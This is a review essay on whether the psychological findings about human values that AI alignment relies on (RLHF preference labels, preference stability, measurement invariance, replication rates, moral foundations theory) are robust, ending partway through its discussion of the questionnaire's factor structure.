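# How robust are the psychological findings about human values that AI alignment relies on?

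## What does alignment assume about human values?

AI alignment research tries to make AI systems behave as people want. Within it, value alignment studies how a system could learn human values and how anyone could check that it acts on them. Few researchers try to write these values down in full. Most let the system learn them from what people do, which of two options they choose, or how they answer a survey.

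These methods all make assumptions about people. Learning from choices makes sense only if the choices reflect something the person cares about and will still care about when the system is in use. Psychologists, survey researchers and behavioural economists have tested such assumptions for decades, mostly without AI in mind. Some have held up well and others have not, so it matters which ones the methods depend on.

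### Learning from what people do

Value learning means any method by which an AI infers what people want from their behaviour, choices or statements. In 2016 the computer scientist Stuart Russell set out a well-known version of the idea in three principles: the machine's only purpose is to realise human values as far as possible, it begins uncertain about what those values are, and it learns about them by observing the choices people make. *AI Safety and Reproducibility* (Sarma, Hay and Safron, 2017) starts from these principles.

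Inverse reinforcement learning turns the last of these principles into an algorithm. In ordinary reinforcement learning, a designer specifies a reward, a number the system receives for good outcomes, and the system finds the behaviour that maximises it. The inverse version starts from behaviour and infers the reward that would explain it. Someone who walks past two cafés every morning to reach a third presumably likes the third best. That inference fails if the person has never noticed the other two, or walks the route out of habit. In 2016, Hadfield-Menell and colleagues recast the problem as a cooperative game in which a person and a machine work towards the same reward, but only the person knows what it is.

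### Learning from comparisons

Language models learn values more directly. Reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF) trains a language model to produce answers that score highly on a model of human judgments. Christiano and colleagues published the basic method in 2017, and in 2022 Ouyang and colleagues at OpenAI used it to make GPT-3 follow instructions.

The process begins with annotators, people paid to compare or rate AI answers. An annotator sees a prompt and two answers and picks the better one. A dataset records the prompt, the preferred answer and the rejected answer.

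The developer then trains a reward model, which gives any answer a score. According to *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2026), developers usually build one by taking a language model already trained on text and replacing its final layer with one that outputs a single number. Nobody observes the true score of an answer, so the developer adjusts the reward model until its scores make the annotators' recorded picks as probable as possible.

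In the final stage, the language model writes new answers, the reward model scores them, and the training algorithm makes high-scoring answers more likely. A penalty limits how far the language model drifts from its starting point. The reward model replaces the annotators in this stage and scores millions of answers that none of them saw.

What connects scores to picks is a formula that the statisticians Ralph Bradley and Milton Terry published in 1952. In the Bradley–Terry model, the chance that a person prefers answer A to answer B depends only on the difference between their scores:

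P(A preferred to B) = 1 / (1 + e^(−d)), where d is the score of A minus the score of B.

Suppose A has a score of 2 and B a score of 1. The difference, d, is then 1, e^(−1) is about 0.37, and the chance of choosing A is 1/1.37, or about 73%. Scores of 102 and 101 would give the same result, because the chance depends only on the difference. Equal scores give 50%, and a difference of 2 gives about 88%.

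Fitting estimates the scores from the picks. If A wins 73 of 100 comparisons with B, the best-fitting difference between their scores is the natural logarithm of 73/27, which is almost exactly 1. During training, the algorithm adjusts the scores to reduce the total loss. A pick adds more to the loss when the current scores make it less probable. With a difference of 1, a pick for A adds 0.31 and a pick for B adds 1.31.

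Economists have long used the same equation. *A Survey of Reinforcement Learning For Economics* (2026) identifies it as a binary logit, a standard model of how consumers choose between two goods. The equation cannot represent someone who prefers A to B, B to C and C to A, because if A beats B by 1 and B beats C by 1, then A must beat C by 2. *Structure from Strategic Interaction & Uncertainty* (2026) gives this limit as a reason to replace the single score with a game between competing answers. Direct preference optimization, a popular shortcut that trains the language model on the pairs without a separate reward model, uses the same equation and has the same limit.

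### How much human feedback is left

Two substitutes for human labels have spread. With AI feedback, another model compares answers, often against written principles. With automatically checked rewards, a program tests the answer, for instance by running the code the model wrote. If developers had stopped using human labels, the psychology of annotators would be mostly of historical interest.

Developers' documents show that human preference labels remain in use, but contain almost no information about how much they contribute. Anthropic's September 2026 system card for Claude Fable 5.1 and Mythos 5.1 states that the company engages crowd workers for "preference selection", safety evaluation and adversarial testing. It also states that post-training, the stage after a model has learned from raw text, aims for behaviour in line with the values in Claude's constitution, which the company wrote.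 The labels are therefore one input, and Anthropic does not give their share. Google DeepMind's *Gemini 3 Pro Model Card*, for a model released in November 2025, lists human-preference data alongside instruction examples and reinforcement learning data. Google's *Public Summary of Training Content for General-Purpose AI models* (July 2026) repeats the list for the whole Gemini 3 Pro family. Neither Google document gives the share of each type of data.

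It is harder to tell whether OpenAI trains on preference labels. OpenAI's *Public Summary of Training Content for GPT-6 Astra* (2026) describes data made by vendors and experienced professionals, conversations from users of ChatGPT and Codex, and synthetic data from three earlier GPT models. It does not mention preference labels, but that may be because the European Union's template for these summaries has no line for them.

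The term RLHF now has a looser meaning in published recipes. *Rufus-Air* (2026), a recipe for post-training an open model, uses it for reinforcement learning against a reward model that someone else had already released. The developers took their prompts from HH-RLHF, a 2022 Anthropic dataset of human comparisons, but ignored its labels during that training and collected no new ones. Any human judgment in that stage came from whatever data the reward model was trained on.

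Nobody outside the companies can therefore say what fraction of a current model's training depends on people choosing between answers, though it is probably smaller than in 2022. AI feedback still depends on people, because the judging model learned from human text and often from human preferences, and people wrote the principles it applies. Automatic checks remove that dependence for the tasks they cover, such as testing a proof or a piece of software, but they can't test whether an answer to a grieving user was kind.

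### Five things the methods need to be true

The most basic assumption is that people have a preference to report. Every record in HH-RLHF contains a chosen answer and a rejected one, so an annotator with no opinion still leaves a record that looks like a preference. Survey researchers call an answer from someone who holds no opinion a non-attitude. A milder case is the constructed preference, which a person forms while answering, from whatever considerations the question brings to mind. Some datasets allow ties. *RENEW* (2026), which uses human comparisons to repair a model of an environment, describes a label of 0.5 for two equally good options, but judging two options equal is still quite a definite opinion.

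If 46 of 100 annotators firmly prefer A and the other 54 have no opinion and pick at random, about 27 of the 54 will also choose A, for a total of about 73. The fitted difference in reward is then about 1. It would be the same if all 100 leaned mildly towards A, each with a 73% chance of choosing it, or if 73 were certain of A and 27 equally certain of B. A reward model fitted to this pair alone would be the same for all three groups, although a sensible developer would want to treat them very differently.

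Alignment also assumes that preferences last. In the cooperative game of Hadfield-Menell and colleagues, the person's reward stays fixed while the machine gathers evidence about it, and each new observation improves the estimate. If the person's values change in the meantime, old observations pull the estimate towards values the person no longer holds. RLHF is vulnerable to the same problem in a cruder form, since annotators give their labels once and people then use the resulting model for months or years.

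A third condition is that equivalent ways of asking a question should reveal the same preference, which psychologists call procedure invariance. Direct preference optimization depends heavily on this because it trains the language model directly on the recorded pairs, including any effect that the instructions or layout had on people's choices. Developers also collect feedback in several formats, including rankings, numerical ratings and written critiques, and combining them makes sense only if they all measure the same thing. *Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026) describes preference data that includes judgments influenced by time pressure and cultural context, annotators who favour longer answers because they look more helpful, and others who reward confidence in wrong answers.

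Alignment also assumes that different people's judgments can be compared. If two annotators both call an answer "respectful", a developer who pools their labels assumes that they mean roughly the same thing by it. This is a much larger assumption when the annotators come from different countries. Durmus and colleagues (2023) assembled a dataset for comparing language models' opinions with those of people around the world. *Normative Common Ground Replication (NormCoRe)* (2026) describes it as 2,556 questions, with human answers, from the World Values Survey and the Pew Global Attitudes surveys. Such a comparison is informative about values only if a question measures the same thing in each country, a condition that survey researchers call measurement invariance. Pooling has a drawback even within one country. According to *A Survey of Reinforcement Learning For Economics*, a reward model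 fitted to a mixed group can act as a hidden social welfare function, a rule nobody chose for trading one person's interests against another's.

The last assumption is that researchers already know the main kinds of value, since a system built around a list of them needs the list to be roughly right. Sierra and colleagues (2021) based part of their formal account of value alignment on the psychologist Shalom Schwartz's theory of basic values, which holds that a fixed set of value categories is common to all cultures and fairly constant through an adult's life. A system built on that theory therefore also assumes that values are fairly stable and can be compared across cultures. Moral foundations theory offers another list, of basic moral concerns such as care, loyalty and purity. Engineers have also written shorter lists, most notably Anthropic's "helpful, honest and harmless". If a list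 omits a kind of value, the system cannot record it, even though annotators may care about it.

Not everyone accepts that using RLHF commits developers to all these assumptions. *From Approximation to Emergence* (2026) calls the Bradley–Terry model a deliberately minimal, local approximation to a complicated process, and denies that it implies human values "are literally scalar or logistic". This is right mathematically, and a developer can find the model useful without believing it is true. But the language model is trained on the fitted scores and not on anything else the annotators might have had in mind, so where the approximation is poor, the error enters the training whatever the developer believes.

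### When a solid finding is bad news

Alignment benefits when some psychological findings turn out to be reliable, but not others. For example, if Schwartz's categories or the stability of people's preferences failed to hold up, methods that build on them would lose their empirical basis.

Framing effects, by contrast, would be better for alignment if they failed to replicate. A framing effect is a change in choice or judgment caused by describing the same options differently. Suppose that 73% of annotators prefer A to B under one set of instructions, and 27% do under another, logically equivalent set. A reward model trained on the first batch alone would learn a score difference of 1 between A and B, and one trained on the second would learn a difference of −1. Mixed in equal parts, the batches yield a 50% preference and a difference of zero, the same result as if the annotators were indifferent.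 The better established framing effects are, the less a developer can trust a label collected under a single wording.

If a bias in people's answers is large and regular, it might be predictable, and a value learner could try to subtract it. Erratic answers contain no consistent error to subtract. A robust bias can therefore be easier to deal with than a fragile one, provided that somebody can say what the unbiased answer would have been.

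### What alignment papers say about values

In *Toward a Theory of Value in AI Alignment*, Smart, Ahmed and colleagues (2026) examined 94 alignment papers and found that 79% neither defined nor described what they meant by values. Preferences stood in for values in 82% of the papers, while 9% based values on principles. About 90% treated values as measurable, 87% used some form of utility maximisation (choosing whatever gives the highest expected score), and 53% treated values as static. In 91% of the papers, there was no reference to a specific group of people whose values the AI should follow. Ouyang and colleagues were among the exceptions. They wrote that their procedure matched GPT-3 to the stated preferences of a particular group, mostly their own annotators and researchers, and not to human values in any broader sense.

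These numbers depend on how Smart and colleagues chose the papers. They started from four highly cited papers, all central to RLHF and Anthropic's assistant research, and gathered 576 papers from 2016 to 2024 that cited them. They then kept those in which value alignment was a main concern. A sample built from RLHF research will naturally contain a lot about preferences and utility maximisation, so the 82% describes that tradition fairly well but is weaker evidence about alignment research as a whole.

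The figures also differ in reliability. At least two researchers scored every paper. They agreed 86% of the time on whether a paper dealt in preferences or principles, and 75% of the time on whether it defined values at all. They agreed only 51% of the time on whether it treated values as static or dynamic, with a Cohen's kappa of 0.13 (0 means no better than chance and 1 means perfect agreement). The 53% figure for static values therefore deserves little weight. Smart and colleagues put their average agreement at around 85%, but the fifteen rates they list average 70%. They acknowledge that the questions were hard to reduce to two or three options.

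Smart and colleagues report that only 29 of the 94 papers stated how many people did the rating. The number was usually below 100, though one paper used 13,000. Elsewhere they report that 77% of the papers with human raters did not state how many, which is inconsistent with 29 papers having done so. By either figure, many papers omit a fact that any psychology journal would require.

*Understanding the Process of Human-AI Value Alignment* (2025), a review of 172 papers, gives the main finding some independent support. It found that some papers did not define value alignment, and that the definitions in the others varied and were often shallow. These are definitions of the task rather than of values, but papers seem to define both loosely.

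Some researchers would answer that they don't need a theory of values. Smart and colleagues quote Burns and colleagues (2023), who worked on getting weak supervisors to train stronger models. Burns and colleagues explicitly set aside the hard philosophical questions because they think a research assistant can avoid catastrophe without an answer to them. That reply is reasonable for their narrower goal, but it is less help to anyone who wants to use preference labels as evidence of what people value. Smart and colleagues go further and reject the economic picture of preferences altogether, but that is a philosophical dispute, separate from whether the psychological claims are true.

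### A proposal to check the foundations

In 2017, Sarma, Hay and Safron called for a systematic effort to replicate the psychological findings about human values that are relevant to AI alignment. Psychology was then in the middle of its reproducibility crisis, as large projects repeated published experiments and often failed to get the same results. Sarma and colleagues argued that if knowledge of human values was going to shape the design of powerful AI, somebody should first make sure that knowledge was sound.

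Sarma and colleagues planned to look for "linchpin results", findings whose confirmation would raise confidence in a whole body of work. Researchers would nominate studies on an open, wiki-style platform and debate them, perhaps through the Delphi protocol, in which experts give opinions over several rounds until they approach consensus. The plan was modelled on the Center for Open Science, which had organised replication projects in psychology and cancer biology. Sarma and colleagues also recognised that some disagreements were too theoretical for replication to settle, and proposed workshops and special journal issues for those.

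Sarma and Hay suggested starting with emotion. Some emotion researchers hold that basic emotions come from evolved programs that humans share with other mammals, while others hold that people largely construct emotions through social inference. The dispute mattered to Sarma and Hay because they had proposed giving an AI a rough initial picture of human values, made up of mammalian drives, human thought and cultural history. An accurate picture would let the system learn from fewer examples, and so make fewer harmful mistakes while learning. By the same reasoning, an inaccurate one would slow its learning. Their list of candidates included little about whether preferences are stable or hold up when questions are reworded, which is the issue that matters most for RLHF.

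In *Integrative Biological Simulation, Neuropsychology, and AI Safety* (2018), Sarma, Safron and Hay called a community replication effort the most immediate next step. They announced a project to collect suggestions for studies on the Open Science Framework, a site where scientists share plans and data. No results from the project seem to have appeared since.

The psychologist Brian Nosek led the largest recent project to replicate social science findings, which involved hundreds of researchers. About half of the findings they tested replicated, according to the University of Virginia's *New, massive study finds only half of social science findings replicate*. The researchers didn't choose these findings for their relevance to AI, so the overall rate gives little guidance about any one of the five assumptions.

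## What does it take to show that a psychological finding is robust?

The finding that about half of social science claims replicate concerns only one kind of robustness. Researchers use words like "robust" and "reliable" for several properties, and a finding can have one but lack another.

Replication means testing a published claim again with new evidence, usually from new participants. Test–retest reliability is how closely people's answers agree when researchers ask them the same question again later. Measurement invariance, introduced earlier, makes answers comparable between groups. A result generalises if it holds for people, places and tasks that the original study did not include.

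The assumption that preferences last depends on retest reliability, and the assumption that different people's judgments can be compared depends on measurement invariance. Training a model on a few dozen annotators' judgments and releasing it to millions of users assumes that those judgments generalise to the users. A successful replication doesn't establish any of these three properties.

### Effects that replicate while individual scores do not

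In the Stroop task, people take longer to name the colour of a printed word when the word is the name of a different colour. Many Labs 3, a project in which many laboratories ran the same experiments, replicated this effect in every attempt. Hedge, Powell and Sumner (2017), in *The reliability paradox*, checked whether individuals' Stroop scores were equally dependable.

Two groups of students did the task twice, three weeks apart. Test–retest reliability, where 1 means perfect agreement between the sessions, was 0.60 in one group and 0.66 in the other. For a similar task with arrows, it was 0.40 and 0.57. A third task used large letters made up of small ones. People recognise the large letter faster, and this effect was robust in both sessions, but its retest reliability was zero. That estimate is rough because it comes from only 40 students, but even its upper limit was 0.29.

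Hedge and colleagues trace the problem to how researchers calculate reliability:

reliability = variance between people / (variance between people + variance between sessions + error variance)

An effect replicates most easily when everyone shows it to the same degree, but that is also when it is least useful for telling people apart. Suppose a task slows people by 60 milliseconds on average. The slowing varies between people with a standard deviation (a typical distance from the average) of 5 milliseconds, and the measurement error has a standard deviation of 15 milliseconds. An experiment with 50 people would easily detect the average slowing, but if nothing changes between sessions, reliability is only 25/(25 + 225), or 0.10. If the standard deviation between people were 30 milliseconds, with the same measurement error, reliability would be 900/(900 + 225), or 0.80.

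The same students also filled in an impulsivity questionnaire designed to measure differences between people, and its reliabilities ranged from 0.70 to 0.91. So a developer who wants to adapt a model to individual users can't assume that a famous experimental effect will distinguish one user from another.

### Three levels of measurement invariance

Nobody can observe directly how much a person cares about, say, the welfare of all people, which Schwartz's theory calls universalism. Survey researchers infer it from answers to several questions, using a model in which each answer has a simple form:

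answer = intercept + loading × strength of the value + error

The loading is how steeply the answer rises with how strongly the person holds the value. The intercept is the expected answer from someone at a fixed reference point, such as an average level of the value. *The comparability of the universalism value over time and across countries* distinguishes three levels of invariance, each stricter than the last.

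Configural invariance requires that the same questions measure the same value in every group. If a question about protecting nature measures universalism in one country and respect for tradition in another, the two countries' scores cannot be compared at all.

Metric invariance also requires equal loadings. A one-unit difference in the value then means the same thing in every country, so researchers can compare relationships, such as how strongly universalism rises with education in each country, but they can't compare the countries' averages.

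Comparing group averages requires scalar invariance, which means equal intercepts as well as equal loadings. Suppose people in two countries hold a value equally strongly, and a one-unit increase in the value raises the answer by one point in both. In the first country, the average answer is 4.0 on a six-point scale. In the second, people customarily express agreement more emphatically, which adds half a point to every answer, so the average is 4.5. The loadings are equal, so metric invariance holds, but anyone who compared the averages would wrongly conclude that people in the second country care more about the value. *Working Adults' Intentions to Participate in Microlearning* describes this problem as a group norm that systematically pushes ratings up or down.

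To test for invariance, researchers fit the model separately in each group, then force the loadings to be equal across groups, then the intercepts too, and check how much the fit worsens at each step. Under one common rule, a drop of up to 0.010 in a standard fit index is acceptable. According to *Structural Validity and Measurement Invariance of the Scale of Oral Health Outcomes*, there is no consensus on which indices or cut-offs are best, so two careful teams could reach different conclusions from the same data.

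People can answer a questionnaire consistently over time even when it fails tests of whether it measures the same thing in different groups. *The Agency, Resources, and Institutional Structures for Sanitation-related Empowerment (ARISE) Scales* describes 16 scales developed with data from two cities. The scales had configural invariance, but six failed the tests for metric and scalar invariance. The privacy scale was one of those six, yet it was not among the few scales with poor test–retest reliability.

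Failures like this are easy to miss because many researchers check only internal consistency, which is whether the questions in a scale correlate with one another. Hussey and Hughes (2020), in *Hidden Invalidity Among 15 Commonly Used Measures in Social and Personality Psychology*, examined 26 scales using data from 144,496 experimental sessions. On internal consistency alone, 88% of the scales looked good, but only 4% still did after tests of retest reliability, factor structure, and measurement invariance between age groups and between men and women. *Commentary on Hussey and Hughes (2020)* (December 2020) objects to such pass-or-fail verdicts and argues that the models did not suit many of the measures. The 4% figure is therefore probably too low, but the gap between the two figures is a good reason not to rely on internal consistency alone.

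Part of this problem disappears when annotators compare answers instead of rating them. An annotator who adds a point to every rating distorts the pooled ratings, but the extra point cancels out when that annotator chooses between two answers. Comparisons don't help if annotators understand a word like "respectful" differently.

### Why published effects are too large

An effect size measures how large a result is on a scale that lets researchers compare studies. Cohen's d is the difference between two groups' averages, divided by the standard deviation within the groups. A correlation, r, runs from −1 to 1. With two groups of equal size, a d of 0.2 corresponds to an r of about 0.10, and a d of 0.5 to an r of about 0.24.

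Journals have long favoured statistically significant results, which by convention are results that would turn up less than 5% of the time if there were no effect. This preference inflates published effect sizes even when every researcher is honest. Suppose the true effect size (d) is 0.2, and 100 teams each test it with 50 people per group. Their estimates will scatter around 0.2 with a typical error of 0.2. An estimate has to reach about 0.39 to be significant in the expected direction, and about 17 teams will reach that threshold. Their estimates will average about 0.50. If only those 17 are published, readers will see an average effect two and a half times the true size.

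Significant estimates are less inflated in larger studies. With 103 people per group, they would average about 0.36. Researchers can also make the inflation worse by trying several analyses and reporting only the one that gave a significant result.

### What SCORE found

In 2015 the Open Science Collaboration published the best-known early attempt to measure how often findings replicate across psychology. The group repeated 100 studies from three leading journals. Of the original studies, 97% had reported statistically significant results, but only 36% of the replications did, and their effects were about half as large on average.

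A decade later, Nosek led a project called SCORE, funded by the US defence research agency DARPA. Tyner, Abatayo and colleagues (2026) published its replication results in *Nature* in April. Their paper, *Investigating the replicability of the social and behavioural sciences*, covers 274 claims from 164 papers, which appeared in 54 journals between 2009 and 2018. The replication teams used the original materials where they could, had their plans reviewed in advance and registered them publicly.

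The usual criterion for replication is a significant result in the original direction, and 49.3% of papers met it. Some papers contributed several claims, and when each claim is counted separately, 151 of 274 (55.1%) replicated. For about a tenth of the papers, the replication found a significant result in the opposite direction. The median r fell from 0.25 in the original studies to 0.10 in the replications. Squaring r gives the share of variation that two measures have in common, which fell from about 6% to about 1% for the typical finding. Of the 58 psychology papers, 49.0% replicated, close to the overall rate.

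The fall from 0.25 to 0.10 is close to the invented example above, where a true d of 0.2 looked like 0.5. Selective publication probably accounts for some of it. In a sample of 200 papers, Tyner and colleagues estimated that 89.6% of claims were significant, far more than unbiased publication would produce if most effects were this small. But the original studies in SCORE had a median of about 200 participants, and at that size selection alone would make a true d of 0.2 look like only about 0.36. Some of the original effects may also have been close to zero, or may have depended on details that changed in the replications.

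The success rate also depends heavily on what counts as success. Tyner and colleagues applied 13 criteria and got rates from 28.6% to 74.8%. Four of them show why the range is so wide:

| What counts as a successful replication | Papers that succeeded |
|---|---|
| The original and new data, combined, show a significant effect | 74.8% |
| The new data don't rule out an effect that the original study had a one-in-three chance of detecting | 69% |
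| The new data alone show a significant effect in the original direction | 49.3% |
| The original estimate lies within the new study's 95% confidence interval | 28.6% |

Combining the original and replication data is a lenient test, because every original result was positive. The confidence interval criterion is strict. If an original study found an r of 0.25 and a replication with 545 people finds 0.15, the replication's interval runs from about 0.07 to 0.23. The effect is clear, but the replication fails because the original estimate was too high to fall within that interval.

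Which criterion matters depends on how the finding will be used. Knowing the direction of a bias may be enough to warn developers that it exists. A system that tries to subtract the bias from people's choices also needs an estimate of its size, so the low success rate is the relevant one for that use.

SCORE also tested whether reanalyzing the same data reproduces published results. According to the Center for Open Science's *Large-Scale Collaboration Releases New Findings on Research Credibility* (2026), repeating the original analysis on the original data gave at least approximately the same result for 74% of 143 papers. For each of another 100 papers, at least five analysts each chose their own reasonable method. They reached the original conclusion in 74% of their analyses but found nearly the same effect size in only 34%. Some of the uncertainty in a published effect size therefore comes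 from the choice of analysis.

### What Many Labs 2 found

SCORE covered many findings, mostly with one replication each, whereas *Many Labs 2* (Klein, Vianello and colleagues, 2018) repeated 28 findings many times. It divided the findings into two sets, each taking about half an hour, and gave them in random order to 15,305 participants in 125 samples from 36 countries and territories. Most samples received only one set, so each finding was tested around 60 times.

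Fifteen of the 28 effects were significant in the original direction. These included a framing effect, a difference in moral foundations between liberals and conservatives, and judgments about two trolley dilemmas. The median effect size (Cohen's d) fell from 0.60 in the original studies to 0.15 in the replications, and nine effects were in the opposite direction.

Klein and colleagues mainly wanted to find out how much results vary from place to place. They found little support for the explanation, often offered when a replication fails, that the new participants or setting differed in some important way. The size of a laboratory's result varied greatly with the effect it was testing but hardly at all with the sample it used. Effects that were absent overall were usually absent everywhere. For 12 of the findings, the original researchers or other experts had named in advance the conditions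 under which the effect should appear, and the data clearly supported them in only one case.

One finding replicated without generalising. An earlier study had found that Americans associate the north of a city with wealth, while people in Hong Kong showed the reverse pattern. In Many Labs 2, the American pattern appeared in Western, educated, industrialised, rich and democratic countries, with an effect size of d = 0.55. In the other countries, d was 0.03, probably because wealthy people live in different parts of different cities. A researcher who had tested only the first group of countries could have replicated the finding repeatedly and wrongly concluded that it held everywhere.

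Only three of the 28 effects differed clearly between the two groups of countries. This is encouraging for anyone hoping to learn about people in general from a limited group of annotators, but the samples were less varied than the number of countries suggests. Participants' average age was about 22 in one set and 23 in the other, and nearly two-thirds were women. Klein and colleagues also chose short tasks that worked in a web browser, so the result may not extend to longer or more personal judgments.

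### What a rate near one half means for a single finding

A replication rate of about one half can describe a mixture of solid findings and very weak ones, so it does not mean that each finding has an even chance of replicating. In Many Labs 2, ten effects succeeded by every criterion that Klein and colleagues could apply, 13 failed by every one, and only five gave mixed results.

Researchers can often predict which findings will replicate. When they bet on the Many Labs 2 findings before seeing the results, the market prices correlated at 0.755 with replication success. In SCORE, two methods of collecting human forecasts were right 76% and 78% of the time, according to the Center for Open Science, while none of three automated methods was consistently effective. The overall replication rate is a reasonable starting guess when nothing else is known about a claim, but direct tests of the claim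 are much better evidence.

A single failed replication is not decisive either. Tyner and colleagues report that their replications had a median 99.6% chance of detecting an effect, but this assumes the effect was as large as the original study reported. A replication with 545 people, the median in SCORE, would almost always detect an effect of r = 0.25 but would have only about a 65% chance of detecting one of r = 0.10. If the odds that this smaller effect exists were even beforehand, the probability that it exists would still be about 26% after one failed replication.

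The replication may also have tested something slightly different from the original study. Tyner and colleagues give the example of a 2009 American study that used President Obama in its materials. A team repeating it years later could use Obama again, the current president or the leader of the participants' own country. The right choice depends on why Obama mattered in the original study.

A successful replication can still repeat the original study's mistakes. If ten laboratories confirmed that annotators prefer longer answers, the finding would be well replicated, but it wouldn't show that people value length.

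## Do people's moral values fall into the categories of moral foundations theory?

AI researchers who want a ready-made list of moral concerns often take it from moral foundations theory, which the psychologists Jonathan Haidt and Craig Joseph proposed in 2004. The theory holds that humans are born prepared to care about a few things, such as suffering, cheating and disloyalty, and that each culture builds its own morality on these concerns.

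*Liberals and Conservatives Rely on Different Sets of Moral Foundations* (Graham, Haidt and Nosek, 2009) explains that Haidt and Joseph went through lists of virtues from many cultures and periods, and kept the concerns that were widespread and also had a published evolutionary explanation. For example, concern for the vulnerable fitted accounts of how empathy and parental attachment evolved, and concern for purity fitted research on disgust and the avoidance of contamination. Haidt and Joseph didn't derive their list from patterns in survey answers.

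The theory's founders also wanted moral psychology to cover a wider range of concerns. Most moral psychologists had studied only harm, rights and justice, but research in India, Brazil and the United States had found that less Westernised people also treat food, sex, clothing and prayer as moral matters, even when nobody gets hurt.

The theory now includes one claim about politics, another about how moral concerns group together, and a third that the same groups exist across cultures. Any of these could be wrong even if the others are right. The political claim has held up best, although the difference between liberals and conservatives is smaller than it first appeared.

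### The five foundations and the questionnaire

Most of the evidence comes from Graham, Haidt and Nosek's *Moral Foundations Questionnaire* (July 2008), which has 30 scored items, six for each foundation. People rate how relevant various considerations are to judging whether something is right or wrong in the first half, and how much they agree with moral statements in the second. Each foundation gets a score from 0 to 30.

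| Foundation | Sample item | Average score of politically moderate Americans |
|---|---|---|
| Care | "Whether or not someone was cruel" | 20.2 |
| Fairness | "Justice is the most important requirement for a society" | 20.5 |
| Loyalty | "I am proud of my country's history" | 16.0 |
| Authority | "Respect for authority is something all children need to learn" | 16.5 |
| Purity | "Whether or not someone did something disgusting" | 12.6 |

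Two further items are used to detect people who aren't paying attention. For example, someone who rates being good at maths as highly relevant to right and wrong is probably not reading the questions.

Psychologists call care and fairness the individualising foundations, because they protect individuals. Loyalty, authority and purity are the binding foundations, which hold groups together.

A relevance rating is a person's opinion about their own moral thinking. Graham and colleagues acknowledge this, calling the ratings "self-theories about moral judgment". Someone might rate loyalty as irrelevant and still be furious with a friend who reported them to the police.

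The early scales were also short and had fairly low internal consistency. The 2009 study used three relevance items for each foundation. Internal consistency was 0.70 for purity, which is the conventional minimum, but only 0.39 for authority, meaning that people's answers to the three authority items were only weakly correlated.

### Do liberals and conservatives weigh the foundations differently?

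Graham and colleagues predicted that American liberals would base their morality mainly on care and fairness, while conservatives would draw on all five foundations more evenly. They did not expect this pattern everywhere, since socialist and communist movements have often put the group above the individual. To test the prediction, they asked people to rate how relevant different concerns were to their moral judgments, to judge statements and scenarios, and to say how much money they would need to violate each foundation. They also counted words in sermons from liberal and conservative churches.

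The political differences in relevance ratings have replicated, but with smaller effects. In Many Labs 2, a project that repeated 28 findings around the world, Klein and colleagues gave the 15 relevance items to almost 7,000 people. Those on the political right gave more weight to the binding foundations (effect size d = 0.29, compared with 0.52 in the original study), and those on the left gave more weight to care and fairness (d = 0.27, compared with 0.43).

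If two groups differ by a d of 0.29, a random member of the higher group will outscore a random member of the lower group about 58% of the time. The figure would be about 64% with the original d of 0.52, and 50% with no difference. So the answers do differ by politics, but someone's politics is a weak predictor of their score.

The low consistency of the scales can't easily explain the drop, because both studies used the same items. One possible reason is that Many Labs 2 covered dozens of countries, and "left" and "right" don't mean the same thing in all of them. *Remapping the foundations of morality* (Zakharin and Bates, 2021) reports that a meta-analysis by Kivikangas and colleagues also found near-zero correlations between foundations and political orientation in samples of Black participants.

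The sermon result has replicated less well. In 2019 the psychologist Jeremy Frimer published two replications with religious texts and six extensions to settings such as politics and the media. The differences between liberals' and conservatives' moral vocabulary were far smaller than in the original study and mostly did not follow the predicted pattern. This matters for AI because language models learn from text, and conservatives may rate authority as more relevant than liberals do without using noticeably more words about it.

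Another problem is that many items bring particular groups to mind. An item about love of country may measure attitudes to the country as well as the value of loyalty. When researchers asked people to name authorities, they mostly named ones associated with conservative politics. To test how much this matters, Voelkel and Brandt (2018), in *The Effect of Ideological Identification on the Endorsement of Moral Values*, randomly gave 542 Americans either the original questionnaire or a version that named liberals, conservatives or middle-class people in every item. For example, "justice" became justice for people who are liberal.

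The table shows how much people's endorsement of each binding foundation, measured on a six-point scale, changes with each step towards the conservative end of a seven-point scale of political identity.

| Group named in the items | Loyalty | Authority | Purity |
|---|---|---|---|
| None (original wording) | +0.22 | +0.27 | +0.34 |
| Conservatives | +0.26 | +0.32 | +0.30 |
| Middle-class people | +0.12 | +0.16 | +0.26 |
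| Liberals | −0.10 | −0.06 | +0.05 |

The most conservative people scored about 1.3 points higher on loyalty than the most liberal with the original wording, but 0.6 points lower when the items named liberals. The last two figures in the bottom row are too close to zero to count as differences.

The middle-class version is the best evidence that the political difference doesn't come entirely from taking sides. Conservatives still scored higher on all three foundations, even though the middle class isn't associated with liberals or conservatives in particular.

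Some of the reworded loyalty items may have measured how much people liked the group, so Voelkel and Brandt ran a second experiment with 416 people and more natural examples. In one, a student calls her professor a fool, and the professor is liberal, conservative or neither. Conservatives judged violations of care more harshly than liberals did when the examples involved conservatives, and less harshly when they involved liberals. Purity was again the closest to a general value, since conservatives scored higher on it even when the examples named liberals, although the gap was smaller.

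These results don't show whether values shape politics or politics shapes values. Hatemi, Crabtree and Smith (2019) concluded that political orientations are more stable than moral foundations, and that moral foundations are more likely to be a product of politics than a cause of it. Harper and Rhodes (2021), in *Reanalysing the factor structure of the moral foundations questionnaire*, take a similar view and suggest that the correlations may partly reflect how the items are framed.

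### Do people's answers form five groups?

If people's moral values fall into the theory's categories, people who care a lot about one purity item should also tend to care about the other purity items, more than their general moral strictness would predict. Factor analysis tests this by treating each foundation as a hidden quantity that influences the answers to its own items, and comparing the correlations this implies with the observed ones.

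For example, suppose each item has a standardised loading of 0.6 on its foundation, and care and fairness correlate at 0.5. Two care items should then correlate at 0.6 × 0.6 = 0.36, while a care item and a fairness item should correlate at 0.6 × 0.5 × 0.6 = 0.18. If the observed correlation between "someone suffered emotionally" and "someone acted unfairly" is also 0.36, people's answers to these two items don't show the separation between care and fairness that the model assumes.

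Researchers sum up the result in indices such as the comparative fit index (CFI):

CFI = 1 − (excess misfit of the proposed model / excess misfit of a model in which no answers are related)

A model's fit score reflects how much it misfits the data beyond what chance would produce. A perfect score is 1, and the usual standard is 0.95. Graham and colleagues published the main validation study of the Moral Foundations Questionnaire in 2011, with data from 34,476 people. The five-foundation model scored 0.824, which was better than models with fewer foundations but well short of the standard. Zakharin and Bates list later scores for the same model of about 0.68 among students in Sweden, South Korea and Hungary, and 0.83 in a national sample from New Zealand.

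The CFI can be low even when the categories are right. It tends to be lower when items correlate only weakly, as they often do when a scale covers a broad idea with a few questions. Another common index, which measures the average error, was acceptable in the 2011 study.

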